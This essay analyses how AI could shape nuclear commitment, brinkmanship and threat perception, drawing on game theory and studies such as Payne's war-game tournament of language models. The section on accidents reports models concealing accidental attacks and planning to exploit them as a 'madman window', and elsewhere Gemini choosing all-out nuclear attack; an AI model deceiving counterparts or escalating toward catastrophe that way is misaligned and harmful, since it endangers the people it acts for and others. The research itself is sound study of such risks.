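The closest real example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system from the Cold War. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, officials first had to activate it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then could not communicate with the Soviet leadership, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Some version of it may still be active.

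Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. It changed who would decide whether to launch, but a person still had to decide. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave officers authority to launch in some circumstances, though without sensors to trigger the transfer.

Perimeter also had a different purpose from the threat in the surveys. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate after an American first strike had killed its leaders. The threat to retaliate was fairly believable even without automation, because a country that has suffered a nuclear attack has much less left to lose by retaliating. Putin's fictional system would start a nuclear war over Estonia. That threat is much harder to believe from a human leader, so automation can add more credibility. Perimeter could also have retaliated even if nobody outside the Soviet Union had known about it, whereas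 Putin's system could influence NATO only if NATO knew about it.

### What the adversary has to know

A machine convinces an adversary that its owner is committed only if the adversary can see the machine, believes the owner cannot switch it off, and learns about it early enough to yield. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window meets all three conditions. Software alone meets none of them, because its owner can change it without the adversary seeing.

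In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove that it had automated its launches. It would not share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. An adversary would also know that leaders hate giving up control of such decisions, and that a government could gain from claiming to have a system it had never built. A public test would show that the system worked, but not that it was switched on. The government could stake its reputation on a public announcement, or rely on the adversary's spies to confirm the claim. The claim would also be easier to believe if the government were losing a war or did not trust its own officers.

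The owner of an automated weapons system wants an off switch in case of a false alarm, but an adversary that knows about the switch can hope that the owner will use it. The switch does not completely undo the commitment, because the weapons still fire unless the leader stops them in time. If the leader hesitates, the system carries out the threat, whereas weapons under human control would not fire until the leader gave an order.

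In their second public survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. People still found the automated threat more credible. This suggests that an automated threat doesn't need to be explicitly irrevocable to seem more credible, although Schwartz and Horowitz didn't tell people that an override existed.

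The risk of collision also depends on timing. Suppose each side plans to switch on its machine at a random moment in the first ten hours of a crisis, and needs an hour to confirm that the other's is on. If a side confirms this before switching on its own machine, it yields. The two sides collide if they choose moments less than an hour apart, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Averaged over who goes first, each side gets 0.81 × 2.5, or about 2.03, hardly more than the 2 it would get in the mixed equilibrium without any machine. If both sides rush to commit within the first hour, they are certain to collide. Faster verification helps only if the two sides don't respond by committing sooner.

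Schwartz and Horowitz would like nuclear powers to sign a binding ban on automated launch that goes beyond an informal understanding between the United States and China. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify. If outsiders cannot tell whether a system is on or off, that secrecy weakens the ban as well as the threat. They still think that a public promise written into each country's own law would give states more to lose by cheating.

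### Racing to commit first

Each side has a reason to hurry because the first visible commitment wins. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in once it learns of a credible commitment, because resisting would make things worse. Other agents then have an incentive to commit before learning what anyone else has done.

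Kokotajlo adds that A's commitment counts as first if B takes it into account when choosing. B might do that by predicting the commitment before A makes it, so going first doesn't really depend on clock time. In a race between AI systems, the important commitments could therefore come long before any crisis, when developers write the software or a system first reasons about its future opponents.

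The hurry is dangerous because each side commits before it has thought things through. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are mathematical definitions of a fair division that sometimes give different results. When the systems meet years later, each considers the other's demand unfair and they go to war. Kokotajlo thought this possibility was serious enough to deserve much more thought, though he did not claim it was the likely outcome.

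The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler case in its research agenda, in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so even if neither AI is unusually aggressive, both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same.

A side could discourage early commitments by sometimes refusing to yield to them. In the chicken game, suppose B answers a committed A by holding just over a quarter of the time. A then gets slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3, so it would have done better if both had yielded. But if A commits anyway, B gets about 0.75 on average instead of the 1 it could have by always yielding. If A expects only the 2 of the mixed equilibrium without a commitment, B has to hold more than half the time to discourage it. B's policy is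 itself a commitment, so A has to know about it and believe it before deciding whether to build the machine.

### Programs that can read each other

Commitments can also help adversaries cooperate if they are conditional on one another. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Ordinarily both defect. But suppose that each submits a program with this rule:

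If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If either player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

The same idea works in chicken if the program yields to an exact copy of itself and holds against everything else. If both sides submit this program, both yield and get 3. A side that submits a different program faces an opponent that holds, so it gets at most 1.

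An exact match is fragile, since one extra space in the code would break it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, build on a program from Oesterheld (2019) that tolerates such differences. With a small probability ε, this program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that lasts about 1/ε steps on average, or 20 steps if ε is 0.05. The last simulated program cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both are certain to cooperate. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 on average, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

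The players still have to agree on which deal these programs should enforce. In chicken, the programs could also enforce a lottery in which only A holds 90% of the time and only B holds the other 10%. A would get 3.7 on average and B 1.3, but B would have no reason to deviate, because if it did, A would hold and B would get at most 1. Program equilibrium can therefore enforce very unequal deals as well as equal ones, and the two sides may fight over which program to use.

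### Revealing a secret only to a safe counterpart

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply conditional commitments to private information, one of Fearon's main explanations for war. In their example, country 1 cannot tell whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 could then attack that point even if the two had reached a settlement.

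Suppose that a strong country 2 has a 60% chance of winning a war over territory worth 1 and loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 to it. After an inspection, country 1 would offer it 0.52 of the territory. If an attack on the weak point then reduced country 2's payoff by 0.1, it would end up with 0.42. Country 2 would therefore do better to refuse inspection and fight, even though both sides would have accepted peace after an inspection without the attack.

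DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side's program make disclosure conditional on the other's program. Country 2's program reveals the information only if country 1's program will accept the settlement and leave the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets its 0.52 without a war. If country 1 submits a different program, country 2 reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, any feasible outcome, including any that wastes nothing on fighting, can be an equilibrium if it gives each side at least as much as it could expect while the other was punishing it.

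The proof shows that peace is possible, but not that both sides would choose the same peaceful outcome. The setting is also idealised. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the necessary transparency or ability to make conditional commitments.

### Making a failed bargain less damaging

Two governments that expect different outcomes may reject even an obvious compromise. In chicken, they could toss a coin to decide who holds firm, which would give each side an average payoff of 2.5. But if each expects the other to yield, each anticipates a payoff of 4 and refuses the toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each side would also have a reason to claim that it expected to win, whether or not it did.

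A safe Pareto improvement avoids this disagreement by changing the game so that every side does at least as well as it would have in the original, however the original would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example about two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can demand the desert or give it up, and it can send an army or only a political leader. If only one country sends an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so by default both send armies.

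Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the countries tell their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| | Default game, with armies | Payoffs the commissions use in the new game | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
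| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so the commissions have no reason to play the new game differently. Where the commissions would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3. Otherwise, the countries get the same as before. In the mixed equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would occur in one play in 16. The new instructions therefore raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can tell that neither will lose from the change without predicting how often war would occur.

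The false value of −3 is essential. If the commissions knew that a clash between leaders was really worth 1, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to win 2 would then refuse to take part.

A similar problem arises if governments raise their demands because they know that a failed bargain will do less damage. In the earlier game of chicken, suppose the two sides agree to limit the disaster so that each gets 1.5 instead of 0. Each side now does better by holding than by yielding, whatever the other does. Both therefore hold and get 1.5, less than the 2 they averaged in the mixed equilibrium before the change.

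The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects governments or AIs to join such a scheme only if joining does not lead the other side to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do form expectations about each other. According to the Center, the paper gives conditions under which each player would prefer to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. Those conditions include assumptions about how each side expects a non-participant to behave, which the Center considers an open question. The players might also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt.

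### What present AI systems cannot do

Most of these proposals assume that each side can read the other's program and be sure that the program controls what the other side will do. A government could show one program to an inspector and run another. Even if it showed the right one, the inspector would find it hard to identify a commitment in a neural network, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that systems from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated in advance.

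A commitment requires the same response every time, but the language models in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark often responded inconsistently. A government could get around this by adding a fixed rule that triggers the response whenever certain sensors detect an attack, but the commitment would then come from the rule, not the language model. A simple program is also easier to inspect than an advanced AI, so it would probably make a better commitment device.

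Sharing code can also reveal secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI could put a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the programs would do. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else. Both governments would have to trust the hardware, which would be difficult for adversaries in the middle of a crisis.

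*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use promises that are easier to check afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. In the desert example, Aliceland could see whether Bobbesia had raised an army, but not whether Bobbesia's commission really treated a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

AI systems would also have to recognise when such a scheme was useful. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports from informal experience that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. It worries that AIs or their developers could make crude early commitments that rule out better arrangements later.

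The demands on verification are also much lower for threats than for cooperation. In the chicken game with a disaster payoff of −8, B yields if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A's machine is real. In the desert example, a country that follows the new instructions gets 1 on average if the other country follows them too, but −5 if the other secretly raises an army. The default is worth 0.75, so if r is now the probability that the other country complies, disarming is worthwhile only if

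r − 5(1 − r) > 0.75

which requires r to be above roughly 96%. The exact figures depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, but the reason for the gap is more general. A doubtful threat can still frighten an adversary into yielding, while a doubtful promise can leave whoever relies on it defenceless. Governments may therefore be able to use AI to make effective threats well before they can use it to make promises that an adversary can safely trust.

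## Brinkmanship and accidental escalation

A government that cannot prove it is committed to carrying out a threat can still put pressure on an adversary by giving up a little control over events. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. Few people would believe a leader who promised to start a nuclear war that would destroy both countries. But a leader can take a step that might lead to war without anyone choosing it, and leave the adversary to decide whether to keep accepting that risk. Strategists call this brinkmanship.

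Schelling pictured two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can move closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel until the one who minds the danger more gives in. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott describe how this worked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy's naval blockade put pressure on the Soviet Union because somebody might open fire. Then a confused American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, and a missile fired without Moscow's authorisation shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to let the danger continue. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) modelled the crisis numerically and concluded that it came very close to the brink.

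### How much risk is worth running

Suppose that conceding is worth 0 to A, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −D. A takes a step that carries a risk r of disaster. If disaster does not follow, B yields with probability q, and otherwise A concedes. On average A gets

(1 − r)q − rD

which beats conceding at once if

r < q/(q + D)

With q = 0.5 and D = 9, the largest risk worth running is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. If B can yield before anyone runs the risk, the limit rises to q/((1 − q)D), or about 11%. Carrying out a threat of certain disaster is never worthwhile, whatever q is, but running a small enough risk of disaster can be.

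B makes the same calculation. Suppose B has more to lose, with disaster worth −19 to it, and also thinks there is an even chance that A will yield. Its limit is then about 2.6%. A 4% risk is worth running for A but not for B, so B should back down. A 1% risk would not make B back down, and an 8% risk would be too high for both. A doesn't know B's limit, so it has reason to start with a small risk and raise it slowly.

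Small risks add up if the crisis drags on. Taking a 2% risk 20 times gives a 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% chance of disaster, even though each risk is well below A's limit of 5%. If B really had an even chance of yielding each time, a crisis would almost never last 20 rounds, so a long one suggests that A has overestimated q. With these payoffs, a 2% risk stops being worthwhile once q falls below about 18%, so A should give up if B's repeated refusals to yield bring A's estimate that low. A system programmed with a fixed estimate of q would keep going.

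AI systems could also take the same small risk far more often than a leader can. If patrolling drones meet an adversary's drones a thousand times a year, and each meeting independently has a 0.1% chance of starting a war, the chance of war over the year is 63%, even though no single meeting would seem alarming.

### A different idea of disaster

The formula assumes that whoever chooses r weighs disaster as the principal would. Suppose A's government values disaster at −9, but its system behaves as if disaster were only as bad as winning is good, so that D is 1. The system's limit is then 33% instead of 5%. If it runs a 30% risk, the expected payoff is 0.05 by the system's values but −2.35 by the government's. A system that gave disaster no weight would have a limit of 100%.

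A system can also take too much risk because it exaggerates how bad conceding would be. If its instructions value conceding at −5 instead of 0, the limit rises from 5% to 43%, even though it still values disaster at −9. If they make conceding as bad as disaster, any risk short of certainty is worth running. In Payne's tournament, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack in a scenario of this kind.

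Ordering a system to avoid catastrophe does not determine how far it should escalate, because its owner also wants it to win. In a 2019 essay, Payne imagined a military system ordered to get what its owner wants without devastating the planet, and asked how much escalation would be too much. The owner would have to supply something like a value of D, which governments seldom state even internally.

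### Who sets the risk

Pauly and McDermott start from a problem that Robert Powell raised for Schelling's theory. If leaders are rational and control their forces, they will keep a limited exchange limited, so nothing is left to chance except accidents and irrational acts. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders don't have to lose control for chance to matter. After an accident, a leader usually still has to choose whether to retaliate, and humiliation, anger or fear may lead them to a choice they would have rejected a week earlier. Pauly and McDermott name three sources of risk: accidents, leaders' imperfect control over themselves, and their imperfect control over other people.

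This suggests splitting r into the chance of an incident and the chance that someone turns it into a war. If those are 20% and 10%, the risk is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Suppose one side delegates its response to an AI system and the chance of an incident stays at 20%. If the system always retaliates, r rises to 20%, which is above both sides' limits in the example. A system that always ignores incidents reduces r to zero, which also removes the pressure on the adversary.

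Neither side can measure the probability of accidental escalation well. Leaders at least know something about how other people behave when they are angry or humiliated. With an AI system, an engineer would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and the trials would have to resemble a real crisis. They would also have to include the adversary's systems, since the risk comes from how the two sides interact, and no government would give an adversary its systems to test.

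The pressure on B depends on how large B thinks the risk is, while the danger to both sides depends on the actual risk. If the actual risk is 1% but B thinks it is 8%, B backs down and A gains with little danger to either side. If the actual risk is 8% but B thinks it is 1%, B holds out and both sides run a risk that neither would have accepted.

Brinkmanship depends on a widespread belief that wars can start by accident. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, describes the strategy as assuming a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Those who argue that states almost never go to war by accident should conclude that brinkmanship is safer than it looks, but also that an adversary who agrees with them has little reason to give in. AI might change the risk of accidental war without changing the belief that it can happen, or the reverse.

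### A machine that always gives way

Payne's 2019 essay begins with a self-driving concept car from Jaguar Land Rover that has large cartoon eyes above its front bumper. The eyes turn towards a pedestrian who is about to cross, but the car detects her with separate sensors. Payne interprets the eyes as a way to make people less certain. Without them, a pedestrian could be almost sure that a car certified for public roads had noticed her and would stop, so she could step out whenever she liked.

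The formula gives the same result. Suppose being hit is 100,000 times as bad as crossing a few seconds earlier is good. If the car will always try to stop, q is 1, and the pedestrian should step out as long as the chance that it fails to stop is below about one in 100,000. A good automated car might meet that standard. Payne expected roads full of such cars to become unworkable, because pedestrians would walk into traffic and the remaining human drivers would cut in whenever they liked.

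A machine that everyone expects to yield ends a standoff, but always in the other side's favour. If a state's uncrewed patrol boats always turned away from crewed ships, an adversary could take over disputed water by sailing into it. Cities could use cameras and fines to deter jaywalkers from exploiting cars that always yield, but no police force has authority over two hostile navies. The state would have to make its boats hold their course at least occasionally, which risks a collision, or make the adversary think they might.

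The car's eyes are an attempt at the second option, and they would probably stop working once enough people had stepped out in front of such cars. An adversary could test patrol boats in the same way, at little risk if its guess is right. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem in Payne's later games without a deadline, where Claude learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back, so Claude kept pressing.

### Accidents in Payne's games

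Those games included accidents by design. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program could replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the danger of miscalculation that turn as low, medium or high. The player whose action had changed learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

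At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games (86%). Of the 46 accidents, 34 affected the side playing the aggressor, which Payne attributes to that side's greater use of nuclear-level actions. Judging from his other counts, the models took between 268 and 310 actions at that level, so accidents affected roughly 15% to 17% of them. The rule would produce about that rate if the models had rated the danger as high nearly every time, so they apparently recognised the danger and went ahead anyway.

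The prompts invited players to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever disclosed one. Some planned to use the impression the accident had made. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini made a similar plan while playing against itself. Claude once raised the opposite concern, that an accident had exposed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

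A player had some reason not to explain an accidental attack. Its opponent might not have believed an honest explanation, because a player that had attacked on purpose would also want the attack to be taken for an accident. But an opponent that gets no explanation will treat the accident as deliberate, and Payne gives examples of models doing so. He does not measure whether looking like a madman made any opponent back down.

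Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, each against Gemini. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950 on Payne's scale), and the program moved it up one rung to strategic nuclear war (1,000). In the other, it chose several tactical strikes (725), which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and the program moved them up three rungs, the maximum.

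Payne states in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 itself chose 1,000, or all-out war, but he repeatedly contradicts this in his main text. The main text is more convincing because GPT-5.2's written reasons describe the 725 option and make no sense as a plan to destroy cities. Anyone who cites these games as proof that GPT-5.2 decided on all-out war has probably relied on the footnotes.

Luck also affected Claude's record. Payne credits Claude with a firm line between threatening cities (850) and attacking them (1,000), and counts ten instances in which it reached exactly 850. That option is only two rungs below all-out war. Suppose that Claude chose it each time, that the chance of an accident was 10%, and that accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely. Two thirds of accidents at that level would then have led to all-out war, and the chance of at least one in ten attempts was

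1 − (1 − 0.1 × 2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Claude never reached strategic war, but on these assumptions it had about an even chance of doing so. A model that reliably stops just short of disaster is still unsafe if something else can push it further.

The games are a poor test of brinkmanship itself. Schelling's threat works because disaster would hurt both sides. In Payne's game, an accident could win the game for the player that suffered it, as happened in both of GPT-5.2's attacks. The opponent also didn't know about the risk of an accident, so a player couldn't use that risk to put pressure on it. The opponent saw a harsher attack than the player had intended, which might make it back down or hit back, but it had no chance to yield before the accident.

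### Whether leaders would feel the danger

There is little evidence on whether AI changes people's sense of a shared risk. The closest measurements are Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, in which automation made accidental nuclear use seem more likely to the British public but not to MPs. The surveys covered a single automated launch system, not a war in which both sides use AI throughout their forces.

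Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, draws on general psychology. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and imagine an adversary is more centralised and disciplined than it is. Both habits make them underestimate the chance of an accident, so they may feel less of the pressure that brinkmanship depends on. Johnson expects AI to make this worse in some respects. People defer to machines because they assume a computer's answer rests on hard data, and they still believe they are in charge after the machine has taken over much of the judgement.

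Emotions could either restrain leaders or lead them to escalate. Johnson notes that frightened people usually avoid risk, while enraged people tend to misjudge it. If AI warfare mainly frightens leaders, they might yield sooner, but a leader who has just lost ships to an adversary's drones may be more angry than afraid. Johnson describes his arguments as mostly deductive, so his conclusions are best treated as testable predictions.

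Researchers could run a fairly simple test in which pairs of people play a game with a known risk of losing everything. They would tell some players that a person runs the dangerous step and others that an AI system does, ask each player to estimate the risk, and record when each one quits. If players quit earlier with the AI system at the same stated odds, it would be frightening them more than the actual danger warrants.

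### Whether unpredictable machines help deterrence

Payne argued cautiously in 2019 that AI systems might help deter an enemy. He imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine", a system that can escalate a confrontation by itself and that its owner cannot stop after switching it on. Nobody can see exactly how such a system reaches its decisions, so an enemy should hesitate before provoking it. Payne thought this opacity could be "a force for stability", but only if the enemy had not switched on a machine of its own. Machines do not feel fear, and with one on each side, he could not tell at what point either would accept defeat.

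Johnson argues that the added danger outweighs any advantage in bargaining. AI brings new ways for a crisis to go wrong, including deepfakes, poisoned data and attacks that a third party disguises as an enemy's. It also speeds up events and could draw in several nuclear powers at once. But he grants that if the danger comes from machines rather than from a leader's nerve, stepping back looks less like weakness and does less harm to the leader's reputation. That could end some crises sooner, though it helps both leaders equally and so gives neither an advantage.

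Johnson has the stronger case, mainly because an unpredictable system is dangerous whether or not the adversary gives in. Kennedy could order his ships home once the missiles left Cuba, but an error hidden in software used throughout a state's forces remains after the crisis ends. This matters because the pressure on B to yield depends on how much yielding reduces the risk. In the earlier example, B's limit was 2.6%, so a 6% risk would make it back down if yielding removed the risk completely. If yielding only reduced the risk to 5%, B would tolerate up to about 7.4%, so it would hold out and both sides would run the 6% risk.

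The results of Payne's tournament offer little evidence that unpredictability works. Gemini described unpredictability as part of its strategy on 29% of turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, and it had the worst record, with four wins and eight losses against the other two. The sample is small, and human opponents, who would have lives to fear for, might have given way more often than the models did.

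A government could try to pressure an adversary without risking accidental escalation by exaggerating how erratic its AI systems are. An adversary that had run the same commercial model through thousands of simulated crises would be hard to fool. If an adversary did believe the exaggeration, it might decide that destroying the systems early was safer than waiting to see what they would do.

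## Misreading an adversary's intentions

If an adversary destroys a state's AI systems early because it fears what they might do, it believes it is defending itself, but the state will probably see an unprovoked attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis examined such misreadings in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and compared two models of how conflicts grow.

In the deterrence model, adversary B wants more than it has and looks for weakness in A. If A makes a concession, B expects A to retreat again and demands more. The usual example is Hitler, who kept going after Britain and France gave way to him in the 1930s. In the spiral model, B mainly wants to be safe. Weapons that A buys for its own defence frighten B, so B arms too, and A takes this as proof that B was hostile all along. The usual example is Europe before 1914. A should stand firm if the first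 model is right and reassure B if the second is right, but both kinds of adversary do many of the same things.

### One act, two readings

Suppose B moves troops to its border with A. B may be an opportunist that will seize territory if A looks weak, or it may fear that A will attack. The table shows A's payoff.

| | B is an opportunist | B is frightened |
|---|---|---|
| A stands firm | 0 (B backs off) | −6 (fear spirals) |
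| A reassures B | −4 (B takes territory) | 0 (the crisis calms) |

If f is the probability that B is frightened, A loses 6f on average by standing firm and 4(1 − f) by reassuring B, so standing firm is better only if f is below 0.4. A cannot infer whether B is frightened from the troop movement if both kinds of B would have made it.

A can learn more from what B does next. Say A starts with f at 0.35, stands firm, and sees B send still more troops. An opportunist would usually back off at this point, so give it a 30% chance of sending more. A frightened B would do so 80% of the time. The probability that B is frightened is now

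0.35 × 0.8 / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3) = 0.59

and A should switch to reassurance.

Jervis explained that governments often fail to switch because they know they don't intend to attack and assume the adversary knows it too. If A thinks B has no reason to fear it, A will expect a B that only wants safety to stay calm, and might put the chance of such a B sending more troops at 10%. A has frightened B, but the same news now lowers f to 0.15 and makes A surer that B is an opportunist.

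Johnson notes that this problem is worse when nobody can tell whether a weapon is meant for attack or defence. AI is an extreme case, because software that sorts intelligence reports can help a state detect an invasion or plan one. He also describes a paradox in which a new capability makes its owner dependent on something an adversary can attack. A state that relies on digital networks to fight may want to strike before it loses them, and its adversary may want to strike while the networks are still exposed. Each side can see the other's incentive, so a defensive precaution may look like preparation for a first strike.

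### How well models forecast each other

In his nuclear tournament, Payne measured the gap between each model's forecasts and its opponent's actions on his scale, which goes up to 1,000. The first column below covers the games without a deadline. A positive bias means opponents went further than the model expected.

| | Mean error | Overall bias | Average miss when the forecast was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
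| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from adversaries, which in Jervis's terms made it more likely to miss an opportunist. Gemini tended to expect too little, which made it more likely to see an opportunist who wasn't there. Claude had almost no bias overall, but when its forecasts were too low, they were off by a wide margin.

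The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often each model's forecasts were too low. Adding the mean error and the bias, then halving the sum, gives the part of the mean error due to low forecasts. For GPT-5.2 this is (97 + 43)/2 = 70 points. Its low forecasts missed by 135 points on average, so about 52% of its forecasts were too low. The same calculation gives 23% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. These estimates assume that all three columns cover the same turns.

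Payne calls the models generally accurate in these games, but an error of 85 is hard to judge because every conventional option falls in the lowest tenth of the scale. More than half of all actions in the tournament were at 100 or below, so a constant forecast of conventional assault (80) would have been within 80 points on most turns. Payne does not compare the models with a simple rule like that, or with a forecast that the opponent will repeat its last move.

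Part of Claude's lead in forecasting may also reflect an easier task. Claude often faced GPT-5.2, which stayed low on the escalation ladder in games without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 had to forecast Claude, which climbed to 850.

Payne says that models occasionally projected their own reasoning onto opponents, though his examples all come from GPT-5.2. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks GPT-5.2 valued consistency so much that it could not imagine an opponent breaking its word on purpose. This is plausible, but GPT-5.2 did not always make this mistake. Later in a game of the same type, it wrote that Claude would jump rungs on the escalation ladder whenever that suited it.

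Some of the models' insight into each other may also have come from the instructions. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic and tolerant of risk, citing its "leadership profile". Payne had written that profile, and each player's briefing included an intelligence assessment of the other leader, which a real intelligence service would have to produce for itself.

The rules of the game also favoured Jervis's deterrence model. Because escalation gained territory, restraint invited attack, and a player that treated its opponent as frightened was bound to do badly. GPT-5.2's restraint might have been the right policy in a crisis driven by fear. Claude argued from both of Jervis's models. In a game against Gemini, it reasoned that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate. Playing against itself, it recognised a dangerous spiral but argued that backing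 down would show every rival that pressure worked, and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes.

### Seeing the danger and forecasting restraint

The models' worst forecasts in Payne's study came from games with a deadline. Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of a 12-turn game when it noted that GPT-5.2 had made nuclear signals without acting on them, but might act out of desperation. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration (250), but GPT-5.2 made a strategic nuclear threat (850) and won. In another game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes.

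Payne concludes that the models saw the danger but could not build it into their forecasts. A third case he cites is weaker evidence for this. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide a real strike, then forecast a nuclear threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. But an accident had turned GPT-5.2's final warning into war, so Gemini had read its opponent's intention about right.

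Asking for a single forecast also leaves out the probabilities a model would assign to other outcomes. If Claude put the chance of restraint at 70% and the chance of a severe threat at 30%, restraint was the correct forecast of GPT-5.2's most likely move, but ignoring the 30% would still have been reckless. Payne's models gave their confidence only as low, medium or high, so his data cannot show whether a model misjudged the danger or estimated it well and failed to act on the estimate. A government that uses a model to read an adversary should ask for the probability of each serious possibility, because it may most need to prepare for a move that is not the most likely one.

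### Forecasting a real war

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran struck back at American bases and several neighbouring states. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the first days of this war to test how five models read a real crisis. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could check. At each moment, they gave the models news articles published up to then and asked how likely each event was.

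The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised its outcome. This matters because models cannot reliably pretend not to know how a past event ended. Every model received the same articles from 12 news outlets, with repeated and conflicting reports left in.

These safeguards were good but incomplete. In its printed answer for 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. It also described Iranian strikes on American bases as past events, although the question was whether Iran would retaliate. Some later text seems to have reached the model, perhaps through news pages updated after their original date. Li and colleagues also chose which moments to ask about after they knew which ones had mattered, whereas an analyst in a crisis has to work that out as well.

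A model that gave a probability of 80% scored 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. The models averaged 0.72, compared with the 0.5 that a model would get by always answering 50%. They did best on questions about the war's economic effects, averaging 0.79. They scored 0.67 both on questions about the war spreading or crossing new thresholds and on questions about political signals and leadership, which depend more on reading intentions.

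This scoring method rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that assigns it 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one that assigns it 100% scores 0.70. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score, 0.63, perhaps partly because it gave more cautious answers.

The models had difficulty interpreting a military build-up in their forecasts for 27 February, which can be worked out from the scores. All five put the chance of American strikes on Iran at 75% or more, but GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen also put the chance that the United States would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action at 60% or more. GPT-5.4 reasoned that the build-up was leverage for the ongoing talks. Claude put the chance of the United States prioritising sanctions or diplomacy at only 36%, reasoning that the deployment had become too large for Washington to withdraw without losing credibility. Claude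 was right this time, but the same argument would be wrong whenever a government builds up its forces as a bluff.

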